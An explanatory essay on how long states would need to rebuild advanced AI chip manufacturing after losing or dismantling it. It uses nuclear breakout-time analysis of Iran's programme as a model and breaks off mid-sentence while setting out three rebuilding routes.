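# How long it would take to rebuild advanced chip manufacturing, and whether that could hold an AI moratorium together

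## Chip plants, AI training and the case for counting rebuild time

In chip manufacturing, reconstitution time is the time from a decision to rebuild until a state again produces enough advanced chips for a stated purpose, such as training an AI system of a given size. It matters to AI governance because training the most capable AI systems takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. A few plants make nearly all of those chips, using machines from even fewer suppliers. War or sabotage could disable the plants, or governments could deliberately remove them as part of an agreement to halt AI development. Nobody could replace them quickly in either case. Some writers argue that this delay would help such an agreement last, since a state that broke it would still need years to rebuild.

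The rebuild time depends heavily on what the state has lost. Replacing a chip plant takes much longer if the companies that made its machines have also gone out of business and their engineers have scattered. The time also depends on how many chips the state needs, which can be calculated from the amount of computation AI training requires.

### What a training run needs

Current AI models are neural networks, which use a very large set of numbers, called parameters, to turn an input into an output. Training means running data through the network and adjusting the parameters after each batch to improve the outputs. Almost all of this work is multiplication and addition. The total number of these operations is the model's training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per parameter for each token of training data,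 where a token is a word or part of one. Two of the six are for computing the output and four are for working out the adjustments. A model with a trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³, or roughly 10²⁶, FLOP.

Nvidia's H100 chip, introduced in 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training. Real training runs get perhaps 40% of that, because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At that rate, a single H100 would take close to 8,000 years to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run. Finishing in 100 days would require about 29,000 of them working at once. The developer would need more chips for the experiments before the run and for serving users afterward.

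Developers own many different chips, so analysts add them up in H100-equivalents, usually by dividing each chip's peak speed by that of an H100. By this measure, Nvidia's later B200 is worth around two and a half. The unit is crude because it ignores a chip's memory capacity and how fast it exchanges data with its neighbours, both of which affect how much of the peak speed a developer can use. It is still the natural unit for a question about rebuilding, because a state that started over would probably not make the same chips it had lost.

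A developer without AI chips would struggle to train a frontier model on ordinary computers. AI chips descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out thousands of identical simple operations side by side. Neural networks need this, and a laptop's main processor is poor at it. The links between machines are another obstacle, because the chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts decentralised training, in which far-apart machines cooperate over the internet, at about 0.1% of the scale of frontier runs. It also estimates that training a single frontier model would tie up 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world. No one could assemble that many in secret, and hardly anyone could assemble them at all. But the estimate assumes today's algorithmic efficiency (how much capability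 a given amount of computing yields), and the share needed would shrink as methods improved.

Most AI chips are also very new. World AI computing capacity grew about a thousandfold between early 2022 and 2026, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). If that is right, the industry built nearly all the capacity now in use in under five years. An agreement that destroyed the chips but left the plants running would therefore gain little time, which is the main reason to look beyond the data centers to the plants.

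### From design to data center

A chip starts as a design. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* explains that designing and fabricating chips take such different skills that few companies do both. Nvidia is "fabless", meaning it designs chips and pays another company to make them. A finished design is a set of files, easy to copy and hard to destroy. But it fits one manufacturer's process, so engineers would have to rework it for a plant that ran a different one.

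A chip plant, or fab, starts with wafers, which are thin discs cut from a single crystal of extremely pure silicon. Producers grow the crystal from molten silicon in a quartz crucible, and most of the quartz pure enough for the crucibles comes from one district around Spruce Pine, North Carolina.

Lithography then prints the circuit on the wafer. A machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating, and the shorter the wavelength, the finer the lines it can draw. DUV lithography uses deep ultraviolet light, at 193 nanometres in its most advanced form. It can reach fairly advanced processes by exposing the same layer repeatedly, but this raises the cost per chip. EUV lithography uses extreme ultraviolet light at 13.5 nanometres, which air and glass both absorb, so the machine must work in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors. Only ASML of the Netherlands sells EUV machines,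 and only Zeiss of Germany makes their mirrors. ASML spent $9 billion and 17 years developing the technology, according to the journalist Clive Thompson, whom the politics newsletter Slow Boring cites in an article proposing the company as a lever for AI policy.

After each exposure, etching machines cut away the material that the pattern leaves bare, and deposition machines lay down new films a few atoms thick. The wafer repeats this cycle for months. Any one step can ruin it, and much of the skill in running a fab lies in making hundreds of steps work together with a tolerable failure rate. According to Stanford University, the air in a fab's clean rooms has a thousand times fewer particles than the air in a hospital operating room, and a plant costs billions of dollars and takes several years to build from the ground up.

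Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) dominates this stage. According to Stanford University, it held over 60% of the world's contract chip-making in 2024 and 90% of advanced chip-making. Samsung of South Korea had around 13% of chip manufacturing and United Microelectronics, also Taiwanese, about 6%. Former Intel directors, writing in Fortune (2025), also put TSMC above 90% of the most advanced output and said it makes nearly all of Nvidia's GPUs. They had good reason to stress the dependence on TSMC because they were campaigning for an American rival, but their main figure agrees with Stanford's.

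Samsung and Intel both own EUV machines and run processes at or near the leading edge, meaning the most advanced method in volume production at a given date. If TSMC's plants disappeared, the world would therefore lose most of its supply of AI chips at once but keep much of the knowledge needed to make more. The former Intel directors, however, say engineers have to work out each new generation of chips in a plant close to the research team, which is in Taiwan for TSMC and South Korea for Samsung. If so, the plants that both companies are building in the United States would always be copies of older ones.

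AI processors need memory that can supply data fast enough. High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips connected by thousands of tiny vertical wires. It sits right beside the processor because moving data off a chip takes several orders of magnitude more energy than moving it within one. In advanced packaging, a manufacturer mounts the processor and memory on an interposer, a base layer dense with wiring, so that together they behave much like a single very large chip. Stacked memory and packaging get less public attention than lithography, but a state that rebuilt its fabs without them would have good processors that were of little use for AI.

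The last stage is the data center. Stanford University describes an Nvidia rack that holds 72 B200 chips and gives off 120 kilowatts of heat, too much for air cooling. At two and a half H100-equivalents per chip, the training run calculated above would fill about 160 of these racks. They would draw about 19 megawatts, as much as 19,000 average American homes.

| Stage | Leading firms | Concentration |
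| --- | --- | --- |
| Design | Nvidia; also AMD, Google with Broadcom, and Huawei in China | One leader, several rivals |
| Wafers | Shin-Etsu and SUMCO (Japan), GlobalWafers (Taiwan), Siltronic (Germany) | A handful of firms |
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | Single supplier |
| Optics for EUV | Zeiss (Germany) | Single supplier |
| DUV lithography | ASML; Nikon and Canon (Japan) | Three makers, ASML far ahead |
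| Etching and deposition | Applied Materials and Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Three large firms, each strong in different steps |
| Advanced fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan); Samsung (South Korea), Intel (US) | TSMC about 90% in 2024 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | Three firms make nearly all of it |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC; ASE (Taiwan), Amkor (US) | TSMC leads for AI chips |
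| Data centers | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and others | Many operators |

No country controls the whole supply chain for advanced chips. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, published in August 2026, the research firm Rhodium Group points out that American dominance in AI chips rests on foreign manufacturers and on single suppliers of equipment and materials across Asia and Europe. The American share of world chip production fell from 37% in 1990 to 12% in 2021, by Stanford University's count. Rhodium Group considers China the only nation with a credible path to a high degree of self-sufficiency across all the technologies AI depends on, from raw materials to devices. China is still well short of that in chips, and its leading AI developers keep naming access to computing power as a core constraint. The time needed to rebuild therefore depends on who is rebuilding. A coalition of the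 present suppliers would be restoring an arrangement it once had, whereas the United States or China on its own would have to learn to make some things it has always bought.

### From slowing chips to dismantling the plants

The idea that governments could control computing through chip factories, or fabs, predates the current AI industry. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern set it out in the early 2010s in *Slowing Moore's Law*, named for the long-running trend of the number of transistors on a chip doubling every few years. Gwern compared the semiconductor industry to a bow tie, because many skills, tools and materials go into a few fabs, and their chips go to countless uses. Gwern argued that a regulator with limited reach should therefore focus on the fabs. Fewer than 14 companies then did most of the world's chip manufacturing. Twenty could make chips of the old 130-nanometre generation,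 but only five could make the 22/20-nanometre generation. A fab cost about $1.5 billion in 1998, and one that TSMC was building in 2012 cost more than $9 billion. For comparison, the Manhattan Project cost $25–30 billion in 2012 dollars.

Gwern argued that if regulation pushed the industry into smaller, more scattered plants, the lost economies of scale would themselves raise prices and slow progress, which is what the regulator wanted. The essay also distinguishes two ways of stopping the trend. Ending research would let the existing plants make some last improvements before progress levelled off. Destroying the fabs while research continued would leave the knowledge "sterile", because every chip would have to be made by hand in small batches. Gwern thought states could destroy the fabs but terrorists could not.

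Gwern was considering how to delay brain emulation, not how to stop AI. Brain emulation means simulating a human brain in enough detail to reproduce its thinking. Gwern assumed that AI built from scratch might need far less hardware, so slower chips would make it more likely that such AI came first. Developers have since reached their best results with very large amounts of training compute, so the argument about delaying brain emulation now applies directly to AI. But the assumption could still prove correct, and if someone found a method that needed little computing, control over fabs would be much less effective.

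In April 2026 the machine-learning researcher David Krueger proposed going further by dismantling the AI compute supply chain through international agreement. Dismantling means the agreed, permanent removal of plants, equipment or the means of making equipment, as opposed to closing or monitoring them. Krueger would get rid of advanced chips and the factories that make them, and shut down much of the work of the leading AI hardware companies. Governments would buy out the firms and pay people who handed in unaccounted-for chips, perhaps well above the market price. Countries would need ways to check on one another. Krueger thinks other countries might well follow if the United States and China agreed, and he sees the United States as the main obstacle.

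The case for such a drastic step is largely a comparison with the alternatives. Krueger fears that if dangerous AI becomes steadily cheaper to build, governments will gradually turn to mass surveillance to stop people from building it, and that if a disaster comes suddenly, they may start bombing data centers. Factories are few and chips are physical objects, so removing them would intrude much less on ordinary life. Krueger allows that governments might still have to watch people who used to work in the industry, because he also claims that TSMC's expertise belongs to the company as a team and not to any single employee. Know-how that people and teams hold but written records do not capture is called tacit knowledge. It makes an industry slow to copy, but it also means that a team that got back together could restart the industry.

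Krueger seems to underestimate how much everyone else would lose. He suggests that undoing a decade of progress in AI hardware would take little from consumers besides AI, since phones and laptops have hardly improved. But the plants that make AI chips also make many other products. TSMC produces most of the chips for iPhones and 5G equipment, as the former Intel directors noted in Fortune. Consumers could live with older designs only if enough older plants stayed open to make them, and each of those plants would be a possible starting point for rebuilding. Krueger also concedes that the plan gets weaker with time, as more chips accumulate and the technology spreads.

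The proposal didn't estimate how long the industry would stay gone. An estimate appeared in an online discussion that July, after the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of AI development, published *AI 2040: Plan A*. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI down, and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group also sketched a longer shutdown, "Plan S". One commenter took the main objection to Plan S to be that any pause will eventually collapse and the race will resume at full speed. To make full speed impossible, the commenter proposed that both sides destroy a large part of their GPUs, the fabs, the most advanced EUV machines and the equipment for building those machines, and disperse the teams so that institutional knowledge was lost. Even if everyone then abandoned the deal and rushed,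 the commenter expected that rebuilding the supply chain and training cutting-edge AI again would take 10 to 20 years, and diplomats could use those years to revive the agreement.

The estimate came with no calculation. It covers both rebuilding the industry and then training a model on the chips it produces, and it applies only if the equipment makers are gone along with the fabs. Another participant in the same discussion gave a figure of 15 to 30 years, which is easy to confuse with this estimate. That figure did not estimate rebuild time. It was a guess at how long heavy restrictions on the supply of computing power could delay superintelligence while algorithms kept improving. The AI Futures Project thought dismantling might be as good as its own plan or better, though it worried about hidden projects.

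Rebuild time matters even if the chip industry is left standing. Under Plan A, each side threatens to destroy the other's data centers if it cheats, and this deters cheating only to the extent that the loss would be slow to repair. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, also from July 2026, describes a cheater who copies out the trained model and new algorithms just before the strike, and so begins the race to rebuild with a decisive lead. That race could be short if the cheater's fabs have survived.

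The decision to dismantle chip plants depends on a similar calculation over a longer period. A state that gives up its chip industry risks a rival starting to rebuild first, and it can accept that risk only if it would notice in time to respond. Does a long rebuild time give states enough warning to trust one another's restraint?

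## How nuclear breakout time is calculated

Arms control analysts estimate this kind of warning as breakout time, which is how long a state would need to go from its permitted position to the forbidden one if it tried as hard as it could. In nuclear policy, the forbidden position is usually having enough weapons-grade uranium or plutonium for one bomb. The best-known estimates concern Iran, which accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 in return for relief from sanctions, under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). The Americans designed that agreement around a breakout time. Their negotiators had instructions to lengthen Iran's breakout time from a matter of weeks to a year and keep it there for a decade or more, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020).

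### Work divided by capacity

Natural uranium contains only 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that reactors and bombs both depend on. Power reactors typically need a few percent and weapons about 90%. Iran raises the share with gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate isotopes by weight. Analysts measure the effort in separative work units, and they know roughly how many units each type of centrifuge does in a year. The estimate is then a division:

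breakout time ≈ (work needed for one bomb's worth − work already done on the existing stock) ÷ (number of centrifuges × work each does in a year)

Most analysts define one bomb's worth of material as the "significant quantity" set by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. It is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, or about 28 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium metal. *Uranium*, a chapter in a guide to the deal from Harvard's Belfer Center, calls the threshold somewhat arbitrary, but analysts needed a common one to make their estimates comparable.

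The JCPOA limited Iran to enriching with 5,060 of its first-generation centrifuges, the IR-1, for ten years. For fifteen years it also capped Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium at 300 kilograms and the enrichment level at 3.67%. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* calculated the breakout time under the centrifuge limit. Production records showed that an IR-1 did about 0.79 units of enrichment work a year, so 5,060 of them would do about 4,000. Making enough material for one bomb from natural uranium also takes about 4,000 units, so breakout would take about a year. The roughly 9,000 centrifuges Iran was running in October 2015 would have needed 6.8 months.

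Olli Heinonen, who used to run the IAEA's inspections, assumed more work and faster machines than the Wisconsin Project in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*. He put the work at 5,000 units because he used the full IAEA quantity of material, where the Wisconsin Project used less, and he assumed each machine could do up to one unit a year. With 5,060 machines, this also gives a year, but the match is partly luck. Heinonen's 5,000 units would take 15 months at the Wisconsin Project's slower rate per machine, and the Wisconsin Project's smaller amount of work would take nine and a half months at his faster rate.

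Both calculations start from natural uranium and ignore the 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium Iran could keep. That stock matters more than its weight suggests, because most of the enrichment work comes early. By the time uranium reaches 3.5%, about four-fifths of the unwanted material is gone. FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) calls such a stock "stored enrichment work", a phrase from the physicists Frank von Hippel and Alex Glaser. By the Wisconsin Project's figures, turning about 1,050 kilograms of low-enriched uranium into enough material for a bomb would take only another 955 units of enrichment work, a quarter of the total, which 5,060 centrifuges could do in 2.9 months.

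Proportionally, the 300-kilogram stockpile would shorten the year by about a fifth, to a little over nine months. Official estimates were still about twelve months because a real plant performs worse than the division implies. Iran had connected its centrifuges to make reactor fuel, an arrangement that would be inefficient for producing weapons-grade uranium quickly. Albright (2015), in his US Senate testimony *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)*, reported more detailed modelling with centrifuge experts at the University of Virginia. For about 6,000 IR-1s and a 300-kilogram stockpile, they found an average breakout time of 12 to 14 months and a minimum of 11 to 12 months.

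### How the year shrank to weeks

The permitted centrifuges could make about 100 kilograms of low-enriched uranium a month, a third of the stock cap, so Iran had to keep diluting the product, selling it abroad or stopping production to stay under the cap. Albright calculated that a stock above about 1,200 kilograms would bring breakout time below six months, even if Iran added no centrifuges.

The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began exceeding the limits in May 2019. By June 2020 it had 1,088 kilograms of low-enriched uranium and was running slightly more than 6,100 IR-1 centrifuges, plus several hundred advanced ones. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) put estimates of breakout time at that point at three to six months. The number of IR-1s had risen by only a fifth, so most of the drop in breakout time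 came from the larger uranium stockpile.

Iran then enriched uranium to 60%. Reaching 20% already takes about 90% of the work needed to produce weapons-grade material, according to the Arms Control Association. The IAEA estimated in February 2026 that about 440 kilograms of the 60% uranium were stored near Isfahan. Further enrichment could turn this into enough material for nine or ten bombs within weeks, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026).

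| Period | Stock of enriched uranium | Estimated breakout time | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the interim deal of November 2013 | About 200 kg at 20%, plus several tonnes of low-enriched | 2–3 months | Arms Control Association |
| Under the 2015 deal | Up to 300 kg at 3.67% | About 12 months | Arms Control Association |
| June 2020 | 1,088 kg at 2–4.5% | 3–6 months | Arms Control Association |
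| February 2026 | About 440 kg at 60% | Weeks, given working centrifuges | Ynet |

Returning to the old limits would no longer have restored a one-year breakout time. *Iran's Short Breakout Time Under JCPOA 2.0* (Misztal and Ruhe, 2022) estimated that breakout would take 4.8 to 6.5 months under a revived deal. Misztal and Ruhe wrote for a think tank that opposed the agreement, but *Coming Up Short*, a later piece in the newsletter Strategic Simplicity, estimated four to five months even if Iran gave up all its 60% and 20% enriched uranium and kept only 300 kilograms of the rest. Iran had learned to build better centrifuges in the meantime, and a limit on equipment provides less time as the equipment improves, even when everyone obeys it.

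The negotiators knew breakout time would eventually fall. Iran planned to replace its IR-1s with better centrifuges after year 10, and Albright, citing officials, expected breakout time to fall to about six months by year 13 and to days at some point after year 15. Some contributors to the Belfer Center's guide expected it to be two to three months at year 15, while others expected a few weeks.

### Machines in storage

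Under the deal, Iran removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges and stored them under IAEA monitoring at Natanz, its main enrichment site, instead of destroying them. The breakout estimate therefore depended on how fast Iran could reinstall them, which was disputed even among people who agreed on almost everything else.

Alan Kuperman, a political scientist at the University of Texas, argued in the New York Times in June 2015 that the true breakout time would be about three months. He assumed that Iran would use some 14,000 stored centrifuges as well as the 5,060 running ones, that it could keep large amounts of enriched uranium in solid form and quickly convert it back to gas, and that it could make a bomb with less than the IAEA's quantity. Graham Allison and Gary Samore disputed these assumptions in the Belfer Center's *The Iran Op-Ed's Fatal Flaw*. They wrote that the deal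 limited solid uranium as well as gas, and that a state building its first bomb would probably want more material rather than less. They added that Iran would need weeks or months to reassemble the stored centrifuges, and that inspectors would notice as soon as it opened the store.

Past installation rates suggest an even longer delay. Richard Nephew, a former American negotiator, wrote in Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* that Iran had installed just over 5,000 centrifuges in the year to November 2012 and 6,000 the next year. At that pace, installing 13,000 would take more than two years. Ernest Moniz, the US energy secretary, told the Senate that reinstalling everything would take two to three years. But the head of Iran's atomic agency said in 2016 that the country could restore its old capacity in 45 days. In the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Iran's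 Breakout Time Drops Below Administration Benchmarks*, Heinonen found this plausible because the pipes, cooling systems and electronics were in storage along with the centrifuges.

Albright testified that if Iran reinstalled two groups of IR-1s a month, the one-year breakout time would shrink to nine or ten months, which he didn't consider a significant change given the uncertainties. If Iran began by reinstalling its roughly 1,000 stored second-generation machines, each worth about four IR-1s, breakout would take six to seven months. He wanted the United States to insist on dismantling those machines so that Iran would find it very hard to use them again.

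Kuperman wanted the old IR-1 centrifuges destroyed too. Nephew thought that would be the worst thing to do, because centrifuges break. Without a store of spares, Iran would demand a factory to make new ones, and a legal factory would make it harder to spot an illegal one. Anyone who proposes dismantling chip plants but leaving some older ones open would face much the same choice between a monitored stock of spare parts and a working industry that makes them.

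### What the number leaves out

Once a state has enough material for a bomb, it still has to build the weapon. Turning the material into a weapon that a missile can carry would have taken Iran another 6 to 18 months, according to Crisis Group's *Missing the point on Iran's nuclear breakout time* (2015). Former American officials spoke of about a year. A leaked Israeli assessment from June 2020 gave six months for the material and about two years for the bomb. In public debate, people often confused the time needed for the material with the time needed for the bomb.

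One bomb would also be of little use. A state that wanted to test its design would need material for at least two, which roughly doubles the time, and no government is likely to risk an attack for a single untested device. Breakout time is a worst case because it counts the material for only one bomb and assumes that nothing goes wrong in a process Iran had never carried out. Iranian officials had reasons to give a longer estimate, and an apparently semi-official Iranian study claimed that making the material would take at least 18 months. Albright and Stricker rejected this claim in *Iranian Breakout Study Drastically Overestimates Time to Nuclear Weapon*.

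The calculation leaves out secret sites, a more serious omission because it understates the danger. It covers only known centrifuges and stocks, but American intelligence agencies thought that if Iran decided to build a bomb, it would more likely do so in hidden facilities, which analysts call a "sneak-out". Iran began both of its enrichment plants in secret and declared them only after Western intelligence agencies had exposed them. Heinonen listed other surprises, including a Syrian reactor and a North Korean centrifuge plant. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the older system of nuclear inspections concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, although every weapons programme involved was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon.

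A secret plant would usually be smaller, so Iran's breakout time would be much longer if it used only secret plants. In that case, how long the breakout takes matters less than when someone detects it.

Breakout time also does not measure intent. According to Crisis Group, Iran's was below six months for four years before the 2015 deal, yet Iran did not break out. Its breakout time fell again in 2019 and 2020, while Iran announced each breach of the deal to the IAEA in advance. The Arms Control Association interpreted the breaches as pressure for sanctions relief rather than a rush to a weapon.

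### Whether a year was enough

A long breakout time is meant to give other states a response window, which is time to detect a violation and act before the violator's advantage becomes decisive. Heinonen split the year into detection time and action time. If Iran cheated openly, he expected the IAEA to notice within about two weeks and its board to need another week or two. If Iran concealed the work, laboratory results from environmental samples would take at least two months, and a second round of samples and explanations at least another. He thought this would leave three or four months to act.

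Heinonen went further in *The Iran Time Bomb*, a Washington Post article he wrote with the former CIA director Michael Hayden and the Iran scholar Ray Takeyh. After a first hint of cheating, they wrote, American agencies would spend months checking it. The IAEA would then argue with Iran about access, possibly for months, and the members of the UN Security Council would need months more to agree on sanctions, which would work slowly. A year might be gone by then. They also expected Iran to cheat in small steps, none serious enough to provoke a crisis.

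Laicie Heeley and the retired general Robert Gard thought a one-year breakout time might be longer than necessary. In *Iran Negotiations Cannot Be Based on "Breakout" Alone* (War on the Rocks), they argued that a military with plans already drawn up could react in weeks, and that the United States might lose the deal by insisting on a year. Crisis Group saw little practical difference between 6, 12 and 24 months, because American aircraft in the Persian Gulf could strike within days.

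These writers disagreed mostly about what the response would be. A few months is enough time for an air strike against an obvious violation, but a year is a short time for a coalition to agree that an ambiguous act is a violation and then wait for sanctions to hurt. Hayden and his colleagues doubted that the United States would use force at all, since it had never done so over a broken arms control agreement. It bombed Iran in 2025, but it had left the nuclear agreement seven years earlier, so the case is weak evidence of how quickly the parties to a working deal would act.

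### After the bombs: reconstitution

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, including those at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. The breakout formula assumes that the centrifuges exist and work, but after the strikes nobody outside Iran could say how many still worked. Analysts had to estimate reconstitution time, which includes repairing or replacing the equipment before enrichment can start. A state that has lost its fabs would be in a similar position.

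The first official estimates were far apart. A leaked preliminary report by the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the setback at a few months. The Pentagon later said one to two years. CIA director John Ratcliffe said Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities, while IAEA head Rafael Grossi thought it could have some centrifuges enriching again within months.

Before the strikes, American intelligence agencies estimated that Iran could produce the material and build a bomb in about three to six months. Afterward they raised the estimate to between nine months and a year, according to Middle East Eye's *US intel says war Iran has not set back Iran's nuclear programme* (2026), which relayed a Reuters report. So one of the largest bombing raids ever on a nuclear programme added about half a year. These estimates come from a few unnamed officials and cover the whole path to a weapon,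 so they aren't comparable to the twelve months of the 2015 deal, which covered only producing the material.

The estimates conflict less than they seem to, because they refer to different end points. Restoring all of Natanz and Fordow could well take years, but getting a few groups of centrifuges running might take months. A few groups could be enough because Iran already had a large stock of uranium enriched to 60%, and most of the work of enriching it to weapons grade was already done. If that stock had been lost too, Iran would have had to start from natural uranium and, even after rebuilding the capacity that the 2015 deal allowed, would have needed about another year of enrichment.

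The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026. President Trump's announced aims included preventing an Iranian bomb (Sullivan, 2026, *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?*). By early May, two months of war had not changed the intelligence estimate. Slattery, Landay and Banco of Reuters reported that the new attacks had focused on conventional military targets, although Israel had hit several significant nuclear facilities.

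Much of the remaining disagreement is about what survived. Experts believe the bombs did not destroy the enriched uranium. The Institute for Science and International Security, which Albright heads, thinks 265 to 287 kilograms of it may be buried at Isfahan and up to 80 kilograms at Fordow, with the rest at Natanz. Most of it is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, and American agencies reportedly believe Iranians can still reach the Isfahan store through a narrow opening. Analysts who think Iran can recover this material will give much shorter estimates than those who think it can't.

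Equipment is even harder to count. Albright warned in 2015 that the deal gave inspectors no way to verify how many centrifuges Iran had made. Iran had about 1,000 second-generation machines installed, but some experts suspected it had built up to 3,000. Any it kept elsewhere would have escaped the bombs. Iran may also have new places to put them. In September 2026, Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* described fresh alarm over a site called Pickaxe Mountain, which Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike.

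Expertise is the hardest part of a nuclear programme to remove. Iran had manufactured and installed more than 20,000 centrifuges by 2016, and the people who did that work already knew how to do it again. The Arms Control Association argued in 2020 that restrictions could lengthen the path to a bomb but could not undo the knowledge, and that an attack might persuade Iran to build one. In August 2026, after both rounds of strikes, Ellie Geranmayeh of the European Council on Foreign Relations said of the programme, "The capability is largely still there."

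The strikes also deprived outsiders of most of their information about Iran's nuclear program. The 2015 estimate of one year used centrifuge counts, production records and stock measurements that inspectors collected on site. Iran now keeps inspectors out of its most sensitive facilities. It may need longer to build a bomb than it did before June 2025, but other states could also take longer to notice that it had started.

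## Setting up the same calculation for chips

Analysts who estimated Iran's breakout time had an agreed target, one bomb's worth of uranium, and a known number of centrifuges. Chip manufacturing has no agreed target, and a state would need to rebuild only after losing some of its machines. An estimate of reconstitution time therefore means little unless it specifies what counts as rebuilt, what the state has lost, who is rebuilding, and how much effort they are making.

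### What counts as rebuilt

A chip plant could count as rebuilt when it makes its first wafer of working chips, when it reaches volume production, or when it has made enough H100-equivalents for a specified training run. The first wafer shows only that the process can work. Engineers must then run more wafers through thousands of steps, find out why chips fail, adjust the settings and try again. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* notes that even a perfect analyst would have to wait for the test wafers. Reliability tests also take time, because some faults appear only after long use.

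The gap between these end points depends on how many chips the state needs. A standard wafer holds about 60 processors as large as the H100's. Suppose a pilot line processes 100 wafers a month and one processor in ten works. It would make 600 working processors a month and take four years to make the 29,000 needed for a 100-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A full-size plant processing 20,000 wafers a month, with half the processors working, would make that many in a day and a half once its first wafers had come through. Even a small line processing 1,000 wafers a month, with 30% of the processors working, would need only about seven weeks. A state could therefore train a large model long before it had restored anything like the present industry, so an estimate of the time to volume production would overstate how much warning other states would get.

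A more demanding end point would be the computing power of a whole AI company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The full-size plant in this example could make that many in about three months, but the small line would need almost eight years.

The analyst also has to specify which number format the training run uses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* defines an H100-equivalent by the chip's speed in an 8-bit format, 1,979 trillion operations a second. The figure of 29,000 chips is based on a more precise format that runs at half that speed. A developer who could do all the training in 8-bit, at the same efficiency, would need about 15,000.

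### What the state has lost, and who is rebuilding

Three cases cover most of the range of damage.

| Case | Fabs | Equipment makers | Staff and records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | One region's fabs lost | Survive | Mostly survive |
| B | Lost | Lost | Survive |
| C | Dismantled | Dismantled | Records destroyed, teams dispersed |

A war over Taiwan could produce case A. TSMC's plants would be gone, but ASML and the other equipment makers could still take orders. In case B, somebody would have to rebuild the equipment industry before equipping new fabs, though the engineers and their drawings would still be available. Case C is closest to what Krueger proposed, and the online commenter's estimate of 10 to 20 years also assumes it. In that case, the engineers would have to relearn much of their tacit knowledge or find one another again. If case B lasted long enough, it would start to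 resemble case C as engineers retired and forgot what they knew.

The same damage would delay some states much more than others. The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) includes the question of how long China or North Korea would need to make an H100-class chip, starting from different realistic supply chain conditions. A coalition of the current suppliers could divide the work among companies that had done it before, while a state working alone would have to make everything it could not buy or smuggle.

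Breakout estimates assume maximum effort, which chip companies normally don't make. The agenda mentions a rumour that TSMC expands slowly because it is unwilling to risk its own money, and raises the question of what the company could do with a $1 trillion government contract. A breakout estimate based on ordinary commercial construction times may therefore be too long, though some steps take a minimum time however much a government spends.

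### The critical path

The shortest time in which anyone could finish the project is the length of its critical path, project planners' term for the longest chain of steps in which each has to wait for the one before. Adding up the time for every step would give far too high a total, because many steps can run at the same time.

The durations in this example are invented. They describe a state rebuilding in case A, where it can still buy machines.

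| Step | Duration (months) | Can start after | Finished in month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Construct the building and clean rooms | 24 | Decision to rebuild | 24 |
| Order and receive the machines | 18 | Decision to rebuild | 18 |
| Install and tune the machines | 12 | Building and machines | 36 |
| Run test wafers until enough chips work | 12 | Installation | 48 |
| Build memory and packaging lines | 30 | Decision to rebuild | 30 |
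| Make the chips | 3 | Test wafers, memory and packaging | 51 |
| Build the data center | 12 | Decision to rebuild | 12 |
| Train the model | 3 | Chips and data center | 54 |

The durations add up to 114 months, but the state has its chips after 51 months and its model after 54. The critical path runs through the building, installation, test wafers, chip production and training. The data center could start three years late without delaying anything. Real data centers also take less time to build than the fab in this example. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites a record of about four months for a frontier data center, and 12 months for the fastest planned gigawatt one.

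If the state spent heavily to put up the building in 12 months instead of 24, it would save only six months, because it would then have to wait for the machines. In case B, suppose the machines took 72 months because someone had to re-create the companies that make them. The model would then be ready after 102 months, four years later than in case A, even though the machines were not on the critical path there. A government choosing what to dismantle should therefore consider how long each thing would take to replace, even if it does not limit production today.

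*Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2009) applies this method to an imaginary country trying to build a bomb. The model has about 200 tasks and 600 rules for which tasks depend on others. The country can pay to speed up a task, but only down to a minimum duration. After an opponent had delayed two tasks, raising the country's budget from $380 million to $480 million saved about ten weeks out of 350. Even without an opponent's interference, buying highly enriched uranium ready-made only shortened the project from 260 weeks to 208, because the country still had to finish the other preparations. Similarly, a state that obtained EUV machines before it had a clean room to put them in would still have to finish the clean room. The model's costs are fictitious, so the exact savings mean little.

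### The shortest of three routes

A state that wants a forbidden AI system may not need to rebuild the industry at all. It could gather chips that survived, make less efficient chips with an older process, or rebuild leading-edge production. The time that matters is the shortest of the three:

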